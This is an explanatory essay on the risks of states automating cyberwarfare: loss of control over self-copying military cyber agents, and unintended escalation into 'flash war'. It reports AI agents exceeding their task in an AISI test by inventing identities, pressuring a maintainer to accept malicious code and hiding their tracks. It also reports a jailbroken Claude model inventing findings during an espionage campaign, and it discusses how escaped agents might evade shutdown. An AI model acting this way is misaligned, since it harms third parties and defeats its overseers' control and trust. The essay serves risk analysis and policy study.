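# How AI safety researchers view automated cyberwarfare by states as a route to catastrophe

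## What the worry is and how far states have automated hacking

State-automated cyberwarfare is governments' use of AI systems to plan or carry out hacking operations with little or no human approval of each step. Governments have hacked one another for decades, mostly to spy and sometimes to sabotage, but until recently skilled people did nearly all the work. Some researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI argue that automating this work could cause a disaster that no government wanted, mainly in two ways. People might lose control of a military hacking system, which would keep operating against their wishes, or automated attacks and responses might push states into a war before anyone could stop it.

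Both routes depend on how much the AI does alone. At the low end, AI helps a human hacker by explaining a piece of code or drafting a deceptive email. A *cyber agent* is an AI system that pursues a hacking goal over many steps by itself. Its operators may require it to stop at certain points for a person's approval, or they may give it a goal and let it run without further approval until it succeeds or fails. Under the safety rules of the AI company OpenAI, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability is to devise and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. State-automated cyberwarfare, as defined above, includes agents that run with occasional supervision or none, but not AI that only assists a human hacker.

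Two groups write about the danger. AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause catastrophe and how to prevent it. Arms-control scholars, including specialists in cyber conflict and nuclear stability, study how states limit weapons and avoid escalation. Views vary within each group, but the two groups tend to have different expectations. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers from the safety side, warns of "flash attacks" that compromise systems before human defenders can respond. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts some short-term openings for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders.

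### Cyberwarfare in the 2023 overview

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) set out the safety researchers' case in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, written at the Center for AI Safety for a general audience. They use "catastrophe" to mean events with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, and "existential" only for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia.

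*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* traces catastrophic risk to four sources: malicious use, in which people set out to do harm with AI; an AI race, in which competition drives companies and states to deploy unsafe systems even though this is in nobody's interest; organizational risks, which are accidents that arise from complex systems and the institutions that run them; and rogue AIs, which people cannot control because the systems are more intelligent than they are. The paper puts cyberwarfare under the AI race, which treats it as a problem of incentives. Each government may have sound reasons to automate, and the danger comes from all of them doing so.

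The chapter on the race begins with military competition. It covers lethal autonomous weapons, which find and kill people without human intervention, then cyberwarfare, then automated warfare in general. The passage on cyberwarfare is only four paragraphs long and makes three claims.

One worry is that AI could make attacks more numerous and more powerful. Software could find more flaws in target systems, and an attacker could run millions of copies in parallel. Attacks would also do more damage if they hijacked AI weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect AI to lower the barrier to entry, and there is now some support for this. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with humans in offensive operations and reached the conclusion in its title. A lower barrier matters little to the major military powers, which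 already employ expert hackers, but it matters more to states that have few.

The claim about infrastructure is more concrete. Computers control physical processes, so an intruder could make components overheat or lock valves until pressure builds to an explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a Russian military cyberwarfare unit that hacked into Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and cut off power to more than 200,000 people for several hours. The attack shows that a state can and will target a grid in this way, but it is little evidence about catastrophe, because power returned the same day and human hackers managed it years before anyone had a cyber agent. The 2023 paper describes AI-enhanced attacks on infrastructure as "potentially deadly". The outages would have to be much longer or much wider to fit that description, and the passage gives no estimate of how much AI would add.

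The remaining claim is that AI could help attackers evade detection and cover their tracks, making it harder to work out who carried out an attack (attribution). This would weaken the threat of retaliation, and a victim might also strike back at the wrong country.

A human hacker with a very good AI assistant could do everything described in these four paragraphs. Hendrycks and colleagues turn to autonomy in the next passage, on automated warfare, where they discuss automatic retaliation and the surrender of decisions to machines. In their summary, they connect the two passages: militaries under pressure adopt AI for cyberwarfare, which helps create a kind of war in which accidents spiral before people can intervene. The worry about states automating cyberwarfare therefore combines stronger attacks with runaway ones, and evidence for the former is not yet evidence for the latter.

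### Whether AI favours attack or defence

AI can also improve defence, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought it unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. They wrote that if attackers gained more, cyberattacks could become more common and create another route to large-scale conflict.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) gives the usual definition of the offence-defence balance, which comes from military studies: the comparative investment each side needs to win. Offence has the advantage when a dollar spent on attack buys more than a dollar spent on protection. The balance in hacking is hard to express as one number. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four ways AI could affect the balance and the character of cyber conflict, and concludes that the field has too many facets for a single answer.

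In most forecasts from 2025 and 2026, whether AI favours attackers or defenders depends on the time period. Announcing a report by its researcher Caleb Withers, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) said that AI has historically benefited defenders, who could use it to scale up their responses, but warned that future models could disproportionately empower attackers. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an attacker's tasks, such as finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, compress easily into fewer steps and less time. AI speeds up defenders' work less, because they have to check alerts, coordinate teams and repair systems that other people are using. The near term therefore likely favours attackers. Over a longer period, defenders may gain a structural advantage because they can see the whole of their own network and an attacker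 cannot, but the National Academies' experts say this depends on investment, better measurement and better incentives.

The best data so far come from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's terms barred Chinese and Russian firms. Mosk used public records of disclosed vulnerabilities to compare the firms that had access with a group of firms, mainly Chinese, that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4% of these firms' disclosed flaws within a month. Relative to the comparison group, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points.

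The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers had not touched, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. Mosk's data support the claim that defenders found many flaws without giving attackers new ones, but they do not establish that attacks declined. Mosk also points out that Anthropic chose the firms, and that users may not have installed a fix just because the vendor made one. The data are further limited as evidence about cyberwarfare because defenders had the better model in this period, an advantage they would not have if two rival states each had one. The records also include only exploitation that somebody noticed, so they might miss a government that quietly used a flaw for espionage.

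On balance, the evidence from 2026 weakens the unqualified claim that AI helps attackers, and it shows that the advantage can depend on who gets a model first. Mosk found that the restricted release left software more secure in some countries than in others. A state with less secure software has a reason to hurry.

### What states have deployed, planned and tested

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the fullest public account of a state using a cyber agent on real targets. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful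 of successful intrusions.

The operators got past Claude's safety training by pretending to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. They also broke the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the extracted data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second.

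People kept the most important decisions. They picked the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and decided which data to take. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human's part took two to ten minutes. The cyber agent acted with human approval, but that approval involved little scrutiny. The report does not establish whether ten minutes is enough to understand several hours of machine work.

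Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it was judging the models of 2025, and stronger ones have come out since. The account is Anthropic's own description of how its product was misused, and the company could see only what happened on Claude. The operation was also espionage and did not cause a power outage.

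The United States also uses AI agents, mainly to defend its own networks, as far as its officers have said publicly. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank heads Army Cyber Command, which runs the US Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, Eubank told a 2026 conference that a task force set up in April was building agents for many of the command's work roles, and that agents already helped to search the Defense Department's network every day. Some play the attacker in exercises. Eubank said that "right now, today, humans are all responsible for risk." In October, Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that Eubank said all work still had a human in the loop. But soldiers now watch agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board inside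 the command decides which of those tasks an agent may do unsupervised, which leaves the command room to loosen the policy.

ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army Cyber Command programme, would go further. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) revealed details from documents circulated to possible contractors, which describe agents that navigate networks autonomously, identifying and "neutralizing" targets. Citing Biddle's reporting, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* that a question-and-answer document for vendors makes offensive missions the main focus. Stanciuc also found a page in the programme's public records requiring that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". In an example from the Army's slides, the tool starts from one laptop, looks for neighbouring devices on the network and produces a version of itself to suit each one, whether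 an Apple tablet, an Apple desktop or a Windows PC.

ECHOTRIBBLE is still a plan. Companies sent in 65 white papers, five companies presented to an assessment team, and the team picked one bid on 8 October 2026, but nobody had signed a contract by late October. That is hard to reconcile with the slides, which put delivery of a prototype at around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. The programme doesn't strictly contradict Eubank, who described what the command's agents do now, while the programme's documents describe what the Army would like to buy. But the difference between "human-in-the-loop" and "minimal human oversight" does show that the command wants less human oversight.

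The most relevant evidence on whether such an agent could work is a laboratory result from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports tests on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, which is a simulated network on which a model can practise an attack. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with strong security controls and no attack route planted by the designers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in without human help in every run they completed, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

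*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which each model started on a machine with access to the network but no login for it. The models were given only the goal of taking administrative control of the research systems by recovering the scrambled form of one administrator's password. They formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Progress had been quick. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI test, a 32-step attack against a weakly defended network, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

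The December test favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects credentials. An error in a router's set-up let the models reach protected services without breaking into the outer machines first, a step the designers had meant to require. The network was small, had no real users and lacked the cloud services that most organisations rely on. The disabled safeguards matter less here than in most discussions of AI misuse, because a government that runs its own model need not install any. But a government's own model may be less capable than the ones AISI tested. Eubank told DefenseScoop that Army Cyber Command had purposely avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost, so the Astra result does not directly measure the Army's agents.

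Zero Energy also had no active defenders. It ran automated protection software, but no person or AI watched for the intruder and responded. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) gives some idea of how much active defenders matter. AI attackers succeeded in 41 to 100 percent of cases on networks without them, including ranges built to military standards, and in 0 to 55 percent when the researchers added AI agents as defenders. Those attackers were older models than the Astras, and AISI has yet to publish a run of Zero Energy with active defenders.

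## How a military race could cost people control of cyber agents

People could lose control of cyber agents gradually, as governments hand more decisions to them, or suddenly, if an agent escapes from its operators. Competition between states makes both more likely.

### Handing over decisions bit by bit

In their 2023 overview, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a loop in which AI speeds up war and faster war requires more AI. Militaries adopt AI because it can make sense of more data than people can. Decisions then come faster, so an opponent that still waits for human judgement falls behind and has to automate as well. Eventually nobody can assess the situation in time, and commanders have to leave the decisions to machines. The overview includes a short story in which military leaders insist for years on keeping a "human in the loop". They would prefer every country to automate less, but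 they don't trust their adversaries to hold back, so they gradually give the human's job to AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that governments could lose control of their military AI systems without ever deciding to give up authority. A military without AI would be no match for one that had it, and each step towards automation would look sensible because it saved time or money. A government could still turn its systems off, but only by exposing itself to attack. The passage on the military is brief, and most of the detail comes from a parallel account of the civilian economy, in which people also lose the skills they would need to take over again. Even so, they don't advise states to avoid military AI. They call AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in command increasingly essential to military strength.

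US Army officials have described the same pressure. According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, the Army held a tabletop exercise in 2026 with executives from 14 technology companies. In the scenario, set in 2027, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had grown into a cyber war, and an adversary's AI repeatedly attacked US military networks and adapted faster than human defenders could respond. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, asked afterwards whether the amount of human involvement should vary with the situation, since the Army might accept more risk in wartime. Lieutenant General Eubank of Army Cyber Command told staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum" for agents.

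The exercise is good evidence that officials feel the pressure, but it does little to show that the threat is as fast as they fear. The organisers wrote the speed of the attacks into the scenario, and the participants discussed the scenario in a seminar instead of simulating the fighting. The officials also want the agents for defence, to stop breaches on the Army's own networks as well as detect them. A mistake by such an agent could disrupt the Army, but it would not release a weapon into other people's systems.

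For espionage, saving labour is a better reason to automate than gaining speed. One person can review the work of only so many agents, so a state that wants to run thousands at once must either hire more reviewers or do without them. In Anthropic's example from the Chinese campaign, the operator spent only minutes on a task that took the agent hours, so removing the operator would have saved little time.

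### When automating is worth the risk

Competition explains why a government would want to automate, but not why it would accept the risk of a disaster that would also hurt it. An invented example helps show when it would accept that risk. Two rival states each choose whether to keep human approval in their cyber operations or automate them fully. Before counting the risk of disaster, each gets a payoff of 3 if both keep approval. If only one automates, it gets 5 and its rival gets 1. If both automate, their advantages cancel out and each gets 3. But each state that automates also adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would take 100 points from each state, an average loss of 1 point each.

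The table shows one state's average payoff after subtracting losses from disaster, first with a 1% risk for each state that automates and then with a 3% risk.

| Risk added by each automating state | This state's choice | Payoff if the rival keeps approval | Payoff if the rival automates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Keep approval | 3 | 0 |
| 1% | Automate | 4 | 1 |
| 3% | Keep approval | 3 | −2 |
| 3% | Automate | 2 | −3 |

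Automating gains a state 2 points, and each percentage point of risk takes away 1, so the break-even risk is 2%. At a 1% risk, automating is better by one point whatever the rival does, so both states automate and end with 1 point each, although they would have had 3 each if both had kept approval. At 3%, even a selfish state keeps approval, because doing so is better by one point regardless of the rival's choice.

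A race alone is therefore not enough to produce a disaster. Governments that knew the risk was large, and expected to suffer all of the harm, would hold back without a treaty. The argument works only if they underrate the risk or bear too little of it. If the true risk is 3% and both states believe it is 1%, both automate and end up with an average payoff of −3. Even when they know the risk exactly, each counts only its own losses. At 1%, a state that also counted its rival's losses from a disaster would see no gain from automating, and counting harm to other countries would turn automating into a net loss.

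"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives an example in which military leaders estimate that more autonomous weapons would bring a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, possibly leading to extinction, while holding back would bring a 99% chance of losing a war. It argues that rational leaders might accept the 10% risk, because people at war often believe they are fighting for their existence. But even if automation guaranteed victory, the choice would make sense only if extinction were less than about ten times as bad as defeat. Leaders who see defeat as the end of their own nation might think so, but only if they ignore everyone else who would die. The example is therefore an extreme case of leaders bearing too little of the harm they risk. It also assumes that defeat is nearly certain without automation, and nobody has shown that requiring human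 approval in hacking would make defeat that likely.

Underrating the risk seems at least as likely. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials in a race to automate AI research would tolerate a risk of 10% or more. No comparable calculation exists for a military cyber agent, so a government under pressure could choose a convenient estimate. Military strength would not prevent an accident either. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, as saying that "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents".

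### Military agents that copy themselves

Dubber and Lazar (2025) describe a more sudden loss of control in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. A MAICA is an AI agent that plans and carries out military cyber operations with full autonomy. Dubber and Lazar argue that such agents could cause a catastrophe, by which they mean an event of low or unknown probability that inflicts enormous losses. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami is near the bottom of the scale they use, so their threshold is far below human extinction.

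Dubber and Lazar base their argument on a comparison with physical weapons. A rogue drone needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so it can do only limited damage before it runs out, which they liken to an industrial accident. Software has no such needs and can copy itself. A military agent might do this because its designers wanted it to survive an attack, or because it found that copies helped it reach its goal. If copies were running on networks in many countries, defenders would have to find every one, because any they missed could replace those they had removed.

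Dubber and Lazar also expect these agents to be dangerous by design. States can coerce an enemy by threatening its electricity, fuel and water, so they are likely to build agents that attack such services. Smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons might want a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed the government or cut the country off from the internet. Such a weapon has to keep working when nobody can give it orders. Competition would push states to deploy agents before testing them fully.

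They accuse two groups of overlooking all this. Safety researchers, they say, describe loss of control vaguely and tie it to a future superintelligence, while military ethicists concentrate on physical weapons and on who is responsible when a machine kills. The criticism of safety researchers is partly fair. The 2023 overview mentions losing control of weaponised AI when it discusses military competition, but it does not explain how a hacking agent would escape. *Superintelligence Strategy* comes closer, describing an AI that copies itself across scattered data centres and steals money to fund its plans. In that account, however, an individual releases the AI on purpose, and no military is involved.

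### Whether an escaped agent could last

A copied agent would be hard to keep running, because large models need specialised chips. These chips use a lot of electricity, and their owners would usually notice the bill. A 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs) considers whether an escaped agent could overcome these obstacles. It defines a HACCA as a system that can attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. At a minimum, a HACCA would match a team of ten experienced hackers with several months and up to a million dollars to spend.

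The HACCA report takes loss of control seriously and describes three ways it could begin. The agent might pursue something other than what its operators intended, an enemy might hijack it, or several agents might interact in ways nobody predicted. But the report considers lasting loss of control unlikely with early HACCAs. An escaped agent would need enough money and computing power to keep running, and early ones might fail before doing much damage. Its goals might also drift, making it less harmful or more so. And its developer would try to regain control or shut it down. Outsiders or developers have stopped some earlier malware, including the WannaCry worm, with a "kill switch", a built-in way to disable it.

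Kill switches are a particular problem for militaries because an enemy who discovered one could disable the weapon. An enemy who found a way to give the agent new orders could turn it against its owner. The HACCA report therefore recommends that states deploy agents only with secure control methods, but acknowledges that these are hard to design. A state in a hurry might decide that a weak switch was more dangerous than none and deploy an agent without one, which would remove one of the main reasons to expect an escaped agent to fail.

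The HACCA report expects that if an agent managed to support itself, steady pressure from the authorities could keep it in check, much as police contain cybercrime without ending it. This containment could fail if agents learned and improved after deployment using few resources, or if a weak or hostile state sheltered them. The report calls these scenarios speculative but recommends that governments prepare early, because there may be little time between the first agent that can support itself and one that is difficult to shut down.

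Dubber and Lazar are more confident that an agent could spread and survive. They concede that splitting a large model across distant machines makes it slow and unreliable, but they call this an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years.

One objection is that autonomous agents are too fragile to work without supervision. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are easier for a machine to understand than a battlefield, because network traffic follows published rules and includes its own labels. They also note that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017, although neither could adapt. The worms show that simple code can do great harm, but WannaCry had a kill switch, and neither worm shows that an agent can survive for long against people trying to remove it. AISI's Zero Energy tests, in which models broke into a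 network unaided, are better evidence against the objection, though the network had no active defenders.

The other objection is that frontier models can take up terabytes, so the traffic from copying them should be noticed. Dubber and Lazar point to four large data thefts in which hundreds of gigabytes left networks without timely detection. They also expect a well-designed agent to install full copies only where it has enough computing power. This shows that an agent might move unnoticed, at least through poorly monitored networks, but it is weaker evidence that the agent could then run unnoticed, since every copy would need powerful chips for as long as it stayed active. The HACCA report adds that data centres can limit how much data leaves them, which could stretch the theft of a large model from days to months, but on present evidence an escape still looks more plausible than long survival.

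### How soon such agents could exist

The HACCA report gives 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when HACCAs might become feasible, and calls its method naive. The estimate is based on time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. The target is a horizon of one month of working time, about 192 hours. In software engineering, the best model of December 2025 had a horizon of about six and a half hours. If software horizons doubled every seven months, they would reach the target in late 2028. Horizons on cyber tasks were shorter and doubled about every eight months, so they would reach it in the second quarter of 2030.

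Newer data suggest that the software date is too late. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report from the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that rate, a model would reach 192 hours after a little under three more doublings, around September 2027, which is more than a year earlier than the HACCA report's estimate.

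The comparison is rough. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, so the new trend does not directly update the 2030 estimate for hacking. A 50% success rate may also be too low for an attack in which one mistake alerts the defenders. The December 2025 model's horizon was six and a half hours at 50% success but only 55 minutes at 80%. If that gap stayed as wide, a model would need about ten more months to reach the target at 80% success, even at the faster rate. A HACCA would also need other skills, such as staying hidden and coordinating many copies, so it could not arrive until the slowest of these had developed. All these dates are for an agent that can run a long campaign, and one that could survive without its operators would probably come later.

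### An agent that exceeded its task

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in a British government test attacked real people's systems without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge that the institute gave to seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

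In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The 10 runs were therefore not independent, which makes it hard to estimate how often such behaviour would occur.

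AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of the test environment. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules. But some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The label fits because the agents pursued the goal AISI had set by means it had not approved.

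Muncaster (2026) notes in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently disclosed tests in which agents escaped a sandbox or reached the open internet and acted maliciously to meet their objectives.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, had such incidents in mind when Biddle asked about ECHOTRIBBLE, the US Army's planned hacking agent. Krueger called it "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous AI a mandate to neutralise threats, given how current systems are known to fail, and said that AI systems had knowingly attacked unintended targets. Krueger is not a neutral observer, having founded Evitable, an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development.

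AISI's incident supports much of this warning. Agents with a hacking goal chose real targets outside their task, and a military agent could do the same on a network shared by soldiers and civilians. Two of the test's unusual conditions, access to outside networks and missing safeguards, would be normal for an offensive military agent. But the incident does not justify the word "knowingly", because AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test.

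The incident is much weaker evidence for the later steps in Dubber and Lazar's argument. AISI does not report that any agent copied itself to outside machines, paid for its own computing power or resisted being turned off. Staff ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. The alert came on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. A military might take even longer to notice a problem with an agent it had built to hide on enemy networks with little contact home.

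## How automated cyberattacks could start an unintended war

A war could also begin while every cyber agent was still under its owner's control. In a hypothetical scenario from Hendrycks and colleagues, an automated system mistakenly detects an enemy attack and retaliates at once. The other side's systems retaliate in turn, and the war is over before anyone has worked out how it began. This is an extreme case of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because an action has unintended effects or is misinterpreted.

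For automated cyberattacks to start an unintended war, several things have to go wrong in a row. A system must report an attack, correctly or not. The victim must blame the wrong state or misjudge what the intruder wanted. The victim's systems must then respond automatically, and the other side's must do the same, before anyone can stop the exchange. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the likely result is an incident that diplomats can deal with.

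### Automatic retaliation against the wrong target

The closest thing to a real system for automatic retaliation is MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that the former contractor Edward Snowden described to *Wired* magazine in 2014. According to the magazine's account, reproduced in Schneier's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014), the software would watch internet traffic for the start of a foreign attack, block it, and then "automatically fire back, with no human involvement". Snowden worried that it could hit the wrong target, because attackers often route their traffic through other countries. In an example quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, someone in China makes an attack look Russian, and the United States ends up "shooting back at a Russian hospital".

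MonsterMind closely matches the argument but is weak evidence for it. The magazine's report described the programme as "in the works", the NSA declined to discuss the details, and Wired's *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously* (2014) said only that the system could be used to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise describe automatic counterattacks as a future possibility. None of these accounts shows that the NSA ever let software retaliate on its own.

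It is already hard to identify the country behind a cyberattack quickly and confidently enough to retaliate, according to the defence magazine War on the Rocks. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, fear that AI could make confident attribution impossible. They also think that AI-enabled activity below the level of war could turn a minor crisis into a major one without the usual steps in between. They give no example of this having happened.

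Uncertainty about who launched a cyberattack is less dangerous when people decide how to respond, because a government that doesn't know who attacked it can wait. Software that retaliates whenever its confidence about the attacker's identity passes a threshold will also retaliate when forged evidence pushes its confidence past that threshold. A third country that learned this rule could therefore forge an attack to start a conflict between two others.

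A state can also identify an intruder correctly but misjudge its purpose. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of escalation in a crisis between China and the United States, describes how a state might strike first because it mistakes espionage for preparation for an attack. Spying can also do damage by accident. According to Snowden, the NSA disabled a major Syrian internet router in 2012 while trying to hack it, which temporarily crippled internet access in the country.

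On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty near Moscow when the early warning system indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. Petrov judged the warning false and ignored it. It turned out to be a rare malfunction. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if an AI had been in control, it could have started a nuclear war.

Petrov's case shows that warning systems fail and that a person with a few minutes to think can catch the failure. But it involved no hacking, and no weapon was set to fire automatically. If Petrov had passed the warning on, his superiors might also have doubted it. People are not always cautious, either. The same overview opens with an incident in the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander,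 happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it.

### Where the idea of a flash war comes from

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "flash war" for a spiral of automated attacks and counter-attacks that is too fast for people to interrupt. The term is at least five years older than their overview and comes from Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who worked at the Pentagon and later joined CNAS. He used "Flash War" as the title of one part of his 2018 book *Army of None*. That part has a chapter on autonomy in cyberspace, so the idea covered hacking early on.

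Scharre modelled the flash war on the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value in minutes, though prices soon recovered. Regulators now use circuit breakers, which halt trading in a stock whose price moves too quickly. In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* draws the same comparison and adds that nobody could test in advance how two adversaries' systems would interact. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre still posed the possibility of a flash war as a question.

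The Flash Crash is good evidence that automated systems can amplify one another's errors, but a cyberwar would probably unfold more slowly. Trading programs share a market where orders take effect almost immediately, while a hacking agent first has to break into its target. Even GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours in AISI's Zero Energy test, which is enough time for one government to contact another.

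A state could counterattack instantly only if it had already broken into the target's network and left a weapon there ready to trigger. The United States revealed in June 2019 that it had planted malware in Russian electrical grids as a deterrent, according to the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019). A flash war in cyberspace is therefore most plausible between states that have already planted such weapons in each other's networks and let software decide when to trigger them. The public evidence that states plant these weapons is far stronger than the evidence that they let software trigger them.

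### Why hacking has rarely led to war

The main objection to this argument is that states have hacked one another for decades without going to war over it. The Cato Institute's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* examined data on cyber operations from 2000 to 2016 and found that few attacks aimed at a dramatic result and that attacks did not tend to provoke further attacks. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* cites studies based on observation, surveys and simulations that find little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, in peace or in war. No state declared war over Russia's NotPetya attack, despite the damage it did.

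In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Erica and Shawn Lonergan attribute this partly to the secrecy and deniability of cyber operations, which give leaders "breathing room" to calm down. Hacking is also so useful for gathering intelligence that leaders may not want to sacrifice their access to carry out an attack. The HACCA report adds that war is extremely costly and that rivals can usually communicate in a crisis, though it notes that the Kremlin indicated after invading Ukraine that its hotline with Washington was not in use.

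Hacking can even replace violence. In June 2019, after Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down a US drone, President Trump called off airstrikes at the last minute because he feared casualties would lead to more fighting. According to War on the Rocks, he instead approved a cyber operation against Iranian computers, and Iran's supreme leader blocked any large, direct retaliation.

Survey experiments support the same conclusion. For the Atlantic Council study, Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano had the polling company YouGov survey 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised one of two fictional nuclear-armed rivals, Green and Purple, in a territorial dispute. The researchers randomly varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether respondents could choose a cyber response. They concluded that even people with more aggressive attitudes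 tended not to choose military force when they had a cyber option.

The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a smaller experiment with 800 online participants, in which about 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation and 18% preferred an escalatory response. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider have also written that the public is hesitant to answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons, which they see as a problem for any government that wants to make a credible threat of nuclear retaliation.

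People seem to consider hacking milder than other kinds of attack, whatever damage it does. Lauren Sukin, a political scientist at Oxford, asked Americans about military strikes that varied in weapon, effectiveness and expected civilian deaths. Respondents preferred cyberattacks to every other weapon, even when the other features were the same. This helps explain why victims hold back from retaliating, but it could also make leaders too willing to approve a cyberattack.

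This is strong evidence against the idea that a government will knowingly answer a hack with missiles. It is much weaker evidence against the risk of automatic retaliation, because a person chose the response in every case. Time to reconsider doesn't help if a system responds without pausing, and a machine following a fixed rule in June 2019 might not have called off the airstrikes.

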